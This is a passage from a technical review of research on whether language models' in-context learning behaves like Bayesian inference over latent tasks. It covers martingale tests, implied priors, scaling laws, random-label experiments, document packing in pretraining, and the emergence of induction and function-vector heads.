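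After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5 7B (2024) had a loss 0.020 bits per flip higher than the Bayesian reference, and the 14B model's loss was 0.011 higher. For sequences of four symbols, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022. These figures were calculated with a 1% share of uniform guessing mixed in, which prevents very large losses. The gap was larger for linear regression with numbers written as text. With 100 examples, the 7B model's gap was 0.13 bits per prediction with one input variable and 0.32 with two.

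A small excess loss after 256 flips is not strong evidence of Bayesian inference, because by then a predictor that reports the observed frequency does almost as well as a Bayesian one. Chlon and colleagues therefore also tested shorter contexts, where the two differ. The models' forecasts, averaged over orders, were closer to the Bayesian forecasts than to raw frequencies, largely because raw frequencies give zero probability to any symbol that has not appeared yet. When add-one smoothing replaced raw frequencies in the comparison, the difference was small and did not consistently favour either predictor, as expected, since the add-one rule is itself Bayesian with a slightly different prior. The results do show that the models smooth their counts, but an induction circuit can also do this.

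Chlon and colleagues traced much of the order sensitivity to position codes, which transformers usually receive for each token. When they restarted the codes at each example, the variance of Qwen2.5 7B's forecasts across orders fell by a factor of about 21, although the model's loss rose slightly. The variance disappeared in a small transformer trained without position codes and designed to pool its inputs evenly.

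On ordinary benchmarks, the benefit of averaging predictions over different orders of the input depended on the task and the model. On 1,200 exam questions, averaging Qwen2.5 7B's predictions over 16 orders of the examples lowered its loss by only 0.002 nats. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 questions, and on 319 of those the model was wrong in every order. On questions that came with several passages of evidence, averaging over the order of the passages lowered the loss by 0.10 nats per token for the instruction-tuned Qwen model but by only 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B.

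### Forecasts that settle down

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They asked a model to answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers kept in the context. They could read the probability of every option directly instead of estimating it from samples. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B (2025).

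In a typical case, the average forecast shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The early shift violates the martingale condition. Sampling a few answers to the plain question beforehand and including them in the prompt reduced the shift, as did fine-tuning the model so that its early forecasts matched its later ones. Combining the two worked best.

The settled forecasts were sometimes less accurate than direct answers. On common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 78% correctly when asked directly but only 50% when its choice came from a long sequence of repeated answers. On science questions, the figures were 81% and 63%. Including five sampled answers in the prompt restored accuracy on both. Fine-tuning combined with five sampled answers also made the model's confidence more accurate on all three benchmarks, but fine-tuning with one sampled answer made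 its confidence less accurate than direct questioning did on two of them.

Kim and colleagues present the settling as a sign that models can reach a coherent belief, though they acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. They attribute the settling to the model conditioning on its recent answers, and a model that merely copied the frequencies of those answers would also settle. The experiment therefore shows that the violation is mostly temporary in this setting, but not that the final forecasts come from inference about the question.

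### Recovering an implied prior

Two predictors can make the same forecast for the next token while holding very different beliefs. Suppose one is certain that a coin is fair and the other thinks the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip. But if each predictor generates a long sequence, updating on its own output, the first produces about half heads and the second produces all heads or all tails.

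Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use this difference to recover a network's implied prior. A "Bayes-filtered transformer" is their term for one trained on sequences from the two-step model. Their method starts from an empty prompt and works as follows:

1. Let the network generate a long sequence by sampling from its own forecasts.
2. Estimate the task from that sequence. For a coin, this is the proportion of heads. For a Markov chain, it is the table of transition frequencies.
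3. Repeat many times. The estimates are approximate samples from the network's implied prior.

Generating sequences from a prompt instead gives samples from the implied posterior. This works because, by de Finetti's theorem, the latent variable of an exchangeable sequence can be read from its long-run frequencies. In a network trained on flips of coins with uniformly distributed biases, the recovered prior was close to uniform. After a prompt with 5 heads and 27 tails, the recovered posterior closely matched the exact one, which has a mean probability of heads of 0.18.

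Aswadi and colleagues tested the method only on small transformers they trained on synthetic data, mainly urns, linear regressions and Markov chains. In regression with eight training tasks, the implied prior concentrated near those tasks. With more tasks, the implied posterior moved towards that of the generalising predictor, and at intermediate numbers of tasks it showed the familiar transience. In the urn experiments, the implied posterior revealed the effect of task diversity, but comparing next-token forecasts at the same prompt length did not.

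For regression prompts from unseen tasks, however, the recovered posterior matched neither reference. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network's actual posterior differed from both references or its generated sequences failed to meet the conditions that make the method valid. This uncertainty would be greater for large language models, because the method needs generated sequences to become at least approximately exchangeable, and Falck and colleagues found violations of a necessary condition for exchangeability.

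### Estimating the latent task in real models

Another approach is to assume that a language model infers a latent task and see whether the assumption is useful. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, use it to predict how performance improves with the number of examples $n$. In the simplest form of their law, the right task has prior $\rho_+$ and gives each correct example probability $P_+$, while all other tasks together have prior $\rho_-$ and give it probability $P_-$. The model's probability for the next correct example is then

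$$\frac{\rho_+P_+^{\,Kn+1}+\rho_-P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{\,Kn}+\rho_-P_-^{\,Kn}} ,$$

where $K$ measures how much evidence the model extracts from each example. This is the posterior predictive for two candidate tasks. With $\rho_+=0.01$, $P_+=0.8$, $P_-=0.2$ and $K=1$, it gives 0.21 with no examples, 0.44 with three and 0.75 with five. A low prior thus delays the improvement without lowering the final level.

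On the synthetic GINC data, the fitted priors were roughly equal for the five tasks, as they should be, and longer examples generally had a higher $K$. When Arora and colleagues fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each curve, the Bayesian formula predicted the remainder most accurately, with a relative error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for a power law. They then tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models from 2024 with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The Bayesian formula had no clear advantage on these models, as the average errors of all four formulas were between 0.160 and 0.168. Arora and colleagues therefore say that the results are compatible with Bayesian inference but do not prove it.

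The fitted parameters can still help explain what instruction tuning changes. In a comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the tuned version had a lower fitted prior for behaviours that tuning was meant to discourage. With enough examples in the prompt, the fitted posterior for those behaviours still rose to a high level. This suggests that tuning made the behaviours less likely at the start without removing the model's knowledge of them, although this interpretation depends on the formula being correct.

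Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, estimated the latent task to choose better examples. Their theory takes its form from topic models, and an early workshop version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models Are Implicitly Topic Models*. They proved that, under their assumptions, in-context classification is as accurate as possible only when the model assigns the task a probability of 1 given the examples. The best examples should therefore be those that give the task the highest probability.

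To choose examples for the prompt, the researchers added a few new tokens to a small language model's vocabulary for each task. They trained only the vectors of these tokens, so that placing the tokens before an input helped the model predict the right label. The trained tokens served as an estimate of the latent task. The researchers then showed the model each candidate example and measured the probability it gave to the task's tokens afterwards. They built the prompt from the examples that made those tokens most probable.

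A model with fewer than a billion parameters was enough to choose the examples, which also helped models with up to 175 billion. On average across eight GPT models and eight text-classification datasets, the method significantly outperformed the baselines, and it also helped with mathematical word problems. Wang and colleagues report that the order of the chosen examples did not matter, as one would expect if the examples left little doubt about the task.

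The transfer between models is good evidence that the same examples are informative for different models, perhaps because their training data are similar. It is weaker evidence that the models perform Bayesian inference, because the method might also favour clear or typical examples, which could help a model that compares inputs without inferring a task.

### Why random labels do little harm

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones usually lowered performance by no more than five percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. They gave models 16 examples from each dataset and tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3, each with two methods of prediction. If the models had learned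 the tasks from the examples, wrong labels should have been much more harmful.

Other changes often reduced performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences reduced it by 3–16 points in most of the set-ups tested, and replacing the labels with random English words reduced it by 5–16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels were possible and how the prompt was laid out.

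A latent-task account can explain this because, as the Stanford AI Lab points out, every part of the prompt can provide evidence about the task. Suppose a model considers three tasks: labelling the sentiment of film reviews, labelling the topic of news stories, and labelling sentiment with "positive" and "negative" reversed. A correctly labelled film review might multiply the odds of the sentiment task over the topic task by 90, and a wrongly labelled one by 10. A few examples therefore make the topic task very unlikely, even if their labels are random.

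Only the labels can distinguish ordinary sentiment from reversed sentiment. In this example, each correct label multiplies the odds of the ordinary task by nine, and each wrong label divides them by nine. If half the labels are wrong, the evidence cancels out and the odds return to their prior value. That prior favors the ordinary task because reversed labels are rare in ordinary text, so the model keeps using the normal meanings. The proof by Wies and colleagues relies on the same idea.

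The account makes a different prediction when all the labels are reversed. Even if the prior favours the ordinary task by a million to one, seven reversed examples are enough to overcome it, because $9^7$ is about 4.8 million. Min and colleagues tried prompts in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, lost nearly 10% of its performance on classification but kept 97% of the benefit of the examples on multiple-choice questions. (With more than two possible answers, wrong labels need not follow any consistent rule, so there may be no reversed task to infer.)

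*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) later reported a clearer effect in larger models, which could follow reversed labels, while small ones mostly kept to the usual meanings. In the latent-task account, a larger model might give unusual tasks a higher prior or extract more evidence from each label. Either change would produce the result, and so would a general improvement in learning from examples. Researchers would need to measure the prior and the evidence per label separately to tell these explanations apart, because a small enough prior can explain almost any failure to follow the labels.

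## What the model assumes about training text, and evidence from real corpora

Applying the hidden-task theory to a language model takes several assumptions about its training data, and most of them are at best roughly true.

### The assumptions

1. One latent task lasts for the whole sequence. Real documents change subject, speaker and format. If the task changes partway through, the earlier evidence becomes misleading. In the two-urn example, each token from urn 1 adds about 1.2 nats of evidence for that urn on average. After 100 such tokens, it takes roughly another 100 from urn 2 to bring the odds back to even.

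2. Sequences are independent given their tasks. A news report and its reprint share much more than a task. If sequences depend on each other, a corpus contains less information than its size suggests. For example, Cagnetta and Christensen's estimate of the data needed to learn a set of topics counts independent documents. If every document appeared ten times, the corpus would have to be ten times as large.

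3. Tasks come from a fixed distribution. Developers can change the data during training, and users' requests need not follow the proportions of web text. If they don't, the network starts with the wrong prior. The total cost is limited: a task with a training frequency of one in a million costs the ideal predictor at most 13.8 nats over the whole sequence. But a short prompt may not contain enough evidence to overcome the prior.

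4. The context is long enough to tell the tasks apart. With coins that land heads 50% and 52% of the time, it takes about 5,750 flips on average to reach odds of 100 to 1. Until then, the forecast is a blend of the two, which does harm only if the tasks predict different answers.

5. The test task is in the support of the prior, meaning that it had some chance of occurring in training. Otherwise the theorem of Xie and colleagues does not apply, though a network that has learned the generalising predictor may still succeed.

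6. Sequences are fresh. If training repeats a document many times, a network can lower its loss by storing the document itself. It then needs only enough context to recognise the document.

7. A context window does not pack unrelated documents together. If it does, much of the context carries no information about the current task, and a good predictor has to work out where the current document began.

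### Unrelated documents in one window

Standard practice violates the last assumption. Most documents are shorter than the fixed-length windows developers train on, so developers pack several into each window, as *SkyLadder* (2025) describes. *In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) used a web corpus of 235 million documents and 306 billion tokens, or about 1,300 tokens per document. At that average length, a window of 8,192 tokens holds about six documents.

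Under ordinary causal masking, the network predicts each token from everything before it in the window, including the other documents. Intra-document masking blocks attention to those documents. If $d_{ij}$ is token $j$ of document $i$, the probability of a window with $n$ documents becomes

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j} P(d_{ij}\,|\,d_{i1},\dots,d_{i(j-1)}) .$$

In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) compared this with three ways of filling the window. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens and tested in-context learning on seven text-classification datasets. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

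| Training windows | Perplexity, 8,192-token windows | Few-shot accuracy, 2,048-token windows | Few-shot accuracy, 8,192-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 9.07 | 63.5% | 62.4% |
| Random documents from one source | 8.85 | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| Similar documents | 8.29 | 70.9% | 69.5% |
| Attention only within each document | 8.08 | 70.5% | 71.2% |

The perplexity test presented each document on its own, which suits the masked model. Masking also improved the few-shot results, which are more informative because those prompts contain many examples.

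Zhao and colleagues also placed an unrelated 256-token document before another document and measured attention. At the 256th token of the second document, models trained without masks still gave 45–52% of their attention to the unrelated document. An even spread over both documents would give it 50%, so these models had hardly learned to ignore it. Attention weights alone do not show how much this affected the predictions.

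Shi and colleagues kept attention across documents and placed related documents together. They represented each document as a vector, linked it to its nearest neighbours, and looked for a path through the corpus that visited every document once and moved between similar ones. They then cut this path into training windows. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on these windows averaged 71.3% on seven classification datasets with 32 examples in the prompt, against 66.0% for a model trained on randomly packed windows. It also did better on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents (21.9 against 10.5), but was no better at answering factual questions from memory.

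Shi and colleagues did not compare their method with masking, so their results are only tentative evidence that a task shared across the window teaches in-context learning. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, masking did about as well as grouping similar documents, so much of the benefit may come from removing distractions. Grouping still did better on HotpotQA in the longer windows, scoring 14.5 against 12.6 for masking.

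The effect of masking attention between documents packed into the same window also depends on the data. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) continued training Llama 3 8B on 64,000-token windows. Masks raised the average long-context score from 53.6 to 54.6 but lowered the in-context learning score from 76.6 to 73.9. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that masks worked best for ordinary packed documents, but attention across documents helped when the documents were related. For natural documents, this benefit appeared only when training went through the data more than once. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), training with packing needed more documents to converge than training without packing, but masks removed the difference.

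Shi and colleagues also provide some evidence about repetition. They removed near-duplicate documents before building their windows. When they skipped this step for a smaller model, its perplexity on Wikipedia was 8.3 instead of 7.3, slightly worse than the 8.2 from random packing. They suggest that the model could copy from the previous document. This result is about copies within one window, so it is weaker evidence about documents that recur in separate training steps.

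### Removing parallel phrases

If masked documents are enough to teach in-context learning, single documents must contain something that resembles a prompt with worked examples. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for what they call parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in the same window that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013".

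To find these pairs, they reasoned that if two phrases come from the same distribution, training on one should help to predict the other. They trained GPT-2 Small for one gradient step on earlier phrases and measured the effect on the last token $x$ of a later phrase that begins with $c$:

$$\alpha=\log p(x|c;w')-\log p(x|c;w),$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are the weights before and after the step. They replaced the last token of the highest-scoring later phrases with a random token, damaging between 5% and 20% of the data in different runs. Then they continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on the damaged text. The tests were nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the last word of a list, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt.

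| Tokens replaced | Average fall in few-shot accuracy above chance |
|---|---|
| Ends of parallel phrases | 51.1% |
| Ends of parallel phrases, sparing repeated word pairs | 37.9% |
| Tokens that depend on distant context in other ways | 17.5% |
| Random tokens | 1.5% |

Even on the copying task, accuracy fell by 82% when the researchers left repeated word pairs intact and damaged only the other parallel phrases, so parallel structures matter beyond literal repetition. After fine-tuning on 128 examples, these models did as well as models trained on randomly damaged text, so they had not lost the ability to do the tasks.

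However, replacing the end of a pattern with noise both removes the pattern and teaches the model that patterns are unreliable. Chen and colleagues chose this method partly so that the models would unlearn what they already knew. The experiment shows that in-context learning depends on such patterns continuing to hold, but it does not establish that the models first acquired the ability from them. The effect was also proportionally smaller in larger models. Average accuracy above chance fell from 17.3 to 5.1 points in the smallest model, a loss of 71%, and from 38.7 to 24.0 in the largest, a loss of 38%.

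The paired phrases were 343 tokens apart on average, and the pairs ranged from punctuation patterns to a basketball player followed by the player's position. If these are the latent tasks of real text, one document contains many of them. That fits Hahn and Goyal's picture of documents built from reusable operations better than the assumption of a single task per sequence.

### Searching for supportive passages

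In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) searched the training data of OPT-6.7B, an open language model, for passages that improve in-context learning. They then looked for what the passages had in common, whereas Chen and colleagues had begun with a guess about which structure matters. The search covered 2.5 million sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 3% of the model's data. For each sequence, Han and colleagues compared the gradient from ordinary next-token training with the gradient that would improve the model's answers to few-shot prompts. They selected the 400 sequences whose gradients matched most closely, updated the model on them, and repeated this up to five times.

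Brief extra training on the selected passages raised few-shot accuracy at detecting spam messages to 64.7%, compared with 46.6% after training on random passages. For classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the figures were 83.2% and 75.9%. Passages selected for a task improved performance on that task in four of six cases. Accuracy without examples in the prompt barely changed, so the passages seem to have improved the model's use of examples.

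Han and colleagues then tested two explanations of how examples help. If examples help a model locate a topic it already knows, as they take Xie and colleagues to imply, the supportive passages should come from the task's domain. The domain should not matter if examples help through a general copying mechanism. For five of the six tasks, the passages were no closer to the task's domain than random ones, and for film reviews they were further away.

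This is evidence against the idea that latent tasks are simply subject areas. It is weaker evidence against latent tasks in general, because a task can also be a format or a rule that recurs across subjects. OPT had also finished training, so it may already have had the domain knowledge it needed. Han and colleagues acknowledge that other passages may have been more useful earlier in training.

The supportive passages had more rare tokens than random passages, and distant context did less to improve the model's predictions of their text. Han and colleagues suggest that these passages are difficult examples in which the model must separate relevant context from distractions. Chen and colleagues likewise found that dependence on distant text was a poor guide to which text matters for in-context learning. Damaging parallel phrases harmed in-context learning about three times as much as damaging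 other long-range dependencies.

The rare tokens are harder to connect to the bursts that Chan and colleagues found useful in image sequences. Han and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues measured how steeply token frequencies fall with rank within a sequence, but Han and colleagues interpret a flatter curve as less burstiness, while Zhao and colleagues interpret it as more. Masking also gave much better few-shot accuracy than packing documents from one source, although the curves were equally steep, so steepness can't fully explain the difference in accuracy.

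### When induction heads form

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appear within a short period early in training, just as the model's in-context learning, measured from its loss, improves. Removing the heads from small attention-only models made in-context learning worse on the same measure. The shared timing was a main reason to think that induction heads drive in-context learning in general.

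*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula for the timing. With $B$ sequences per batch and $C$ tokens per sequence, the heads begin to form after approximately

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

training updates. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this is about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. A batch of 512 sequences reduces the number of updates to about 780 but raises the number of tokens to roughly 410 million. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 for models with between 50 million and seven billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

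The same paper then varied the text itself. It generated sequences from the frequencies of word pairs in web text and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the proportion of tokens that repeat an earlier token A after the pair A B has occurred. Reliability is the probability that B follows again. In 60 two-layer networks, induction heads formed when reliability exceeded approximately

$$0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378} .$$

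B must follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are such repeats, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are.

All these sequences used the same table of transitions, so they had no topics or document-level tasks. Local repetition was enough to produce induction heads, provided that each token also carried some information about the next. When the underlying source drew tokens independently, the usual attention pattern did not appear even when repetition had 90% frequency and 90% reliability, although other measures showed partial copying. When repetition was weak, a realistic distribution of word frequencies and groups of similar words allowed induction heads to form.

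One can still describe repetition with a hidden variable, namely which token follows A in this sequence. It is unknown until it appears, much like the trigger pairs of Bietti and colleagues. But this variable describes only one pair of tokens. Explaining why induction heads form does not require a theory in which each document has a topic or a task.

### In-context learning beyond copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether other kinds of in-context learning depend on local repetition. They trained a one-billion-parameter model, excluding from the loss any token that completed a repeated pair (31.7% of training tokens). By the end of training, the model's accuracy at continuing repeated random strings was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. In an earlier control, excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect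 on copying.

They then tested 34 tasks that usually require an answer not in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. The altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, the altered model did better, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models began to improve at about the same time. Copying therefore seems unnecessary for learning these tasks, although both models were weak and the main comparison used one training run for each. The altered model still had repeated text in its context, because the method removed only the reward for predicting it.

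Studies of trained models separate the mechanisms further. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to seven billion parameters. A function-vector head carries information about which task the examples show. Yin and Steinhardt found these heads by shuffling the labels in a prompt, replacing one head's output with its average over correctly labeled prompts for the same task, and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose.

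They took the top 2% of heads of each kind. Seven models had no overlap between the two groups, and the others had 5–15%. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads did much more damage. The loss-based measure of Olsson and colleagues instead depended more on induction heads in all but the smallest models. Şahin and colleagues found that this measure mostly reflects copying, so the earlier evidence and the newer results largely concern different abilities.

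Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed later in training. This led Yin and Steinhardt to speculate that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help a model learn the more complex function-vector heads. The results of Şahin and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the more complex mechanism with much less of that help.

Copying can also involve meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the whole word or its meaning. Disabling these concept-level heads in Llama 2 7B hurt translation and synonym tasks but not the copying of nonsense. Disabling ordinary induction heads had the opposite effect, and the model sometimes paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. In another test, they moved the concept-level heads' outputs from a Spanish–Italian prompt into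 a Japanese–Chinese one. This changed which word the model translated, but the output was still in Chinese. With other language pairs, moving the function-vector heads' outputs changed the output language but not the word being translated.

These findings limit how far the Markov-chain results apply to language models. States in those chains have no meanings, so a circuit that matches identical tokens is enough to implement the generalising predictor. But to translate, a model must identify an operation and apply it to a word that may not have appeared earlier in the prompt. Function-vector heads are more like the pooled task vector that Gibson and colleagues found for memorised chains than like the induction circuit, although nobody has shown that the heads and the task vector work the same way.

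Models take much longer to learn to combine rules from a prompt than to copy from it. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models prompts that defined word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many". The prompts showed three of the four combinations on invented words and asked for the missing one. Six models strongly preferred an answer copied from a similar example, eight strongly preferred the correct combination, and three fell in between. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the requested meaning began to influence OLMo 2 7B's answer more than the similar example did, but accuracy passed chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens.

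Yang and colleagues also tested which text teaches this ability. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a billion extra tokens of natural passages that define a term and later use it, but it still followed the similar example. Synthetic documents with definitions of endings followed by questions about them did teach the model to combine the rules. Natural definitions might help with far more data, but their presence in a corpus doesn't show that a model will learn to apply them.

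### Many hidden-task models fit the same text

A latent-task model could predict a corpus perfectly even if its tasks weren't real, because a model with unrestricted tasks can fit any corpus. For example, each possible document can be its own task, which is chosen with that document's probability and always generates it. This mixture matches the distribution of documents exactly but explains nothing about it. A useful model therefore needs restrictions, such as having far fewer tasks than documents.

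Even with restrictions, more than one explanation may fit the data. For example, suppose an urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. After $h$ reds in $n$ draws, the probability that the next ball is red is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. This is the add-one rule, which also gives the probability of heads for a coin whose hidden bias came from a uniform distribution, so the two processes produce sequences with exactly the same probabilities. No amount of data can therefore distinguish the coin, which has a hidden task, from the urn, where each draw only makes its colour more likely in later draws.

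The number of tasks can be equally uncertain. Suppose each sequence has at most three flips. A uniform distribution over all biases then gives the same probabilities as an equal mixture of just two coins, with biases of

$$\tfrac12\pm\tfrac1{\sqrt{12}}\approx0.21\ \text{and}\ 0.79 .$$

The uniform distribution over coin biases and the mixture of two coins both give three heads a probability of 0.25. They first differ at four flips, where the probability of all heads is 0.200 under the uniform distribution and 0.194 under the two coins. In general, $D$ coins with suitable biases and frequencies can match the uniform distribution for sequences of up to $2D-1$ flips. With short sequences, then, we could not tell whether the task diversity is two or infinite even if we knew the text's distribution exactly.

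If swapping an activation changes the task that a language model performs, the model uses something like a task variable. But it may have learned that variable because it is a convenient summary of the text, whether or not the text was generated that way. Researchers can check a fitted model against independent records of some hidden variables, such as a document's language or author. No such records exist for most of the tasks that people put in prompts, so a good fit does not show that those tasks existed in the training data.
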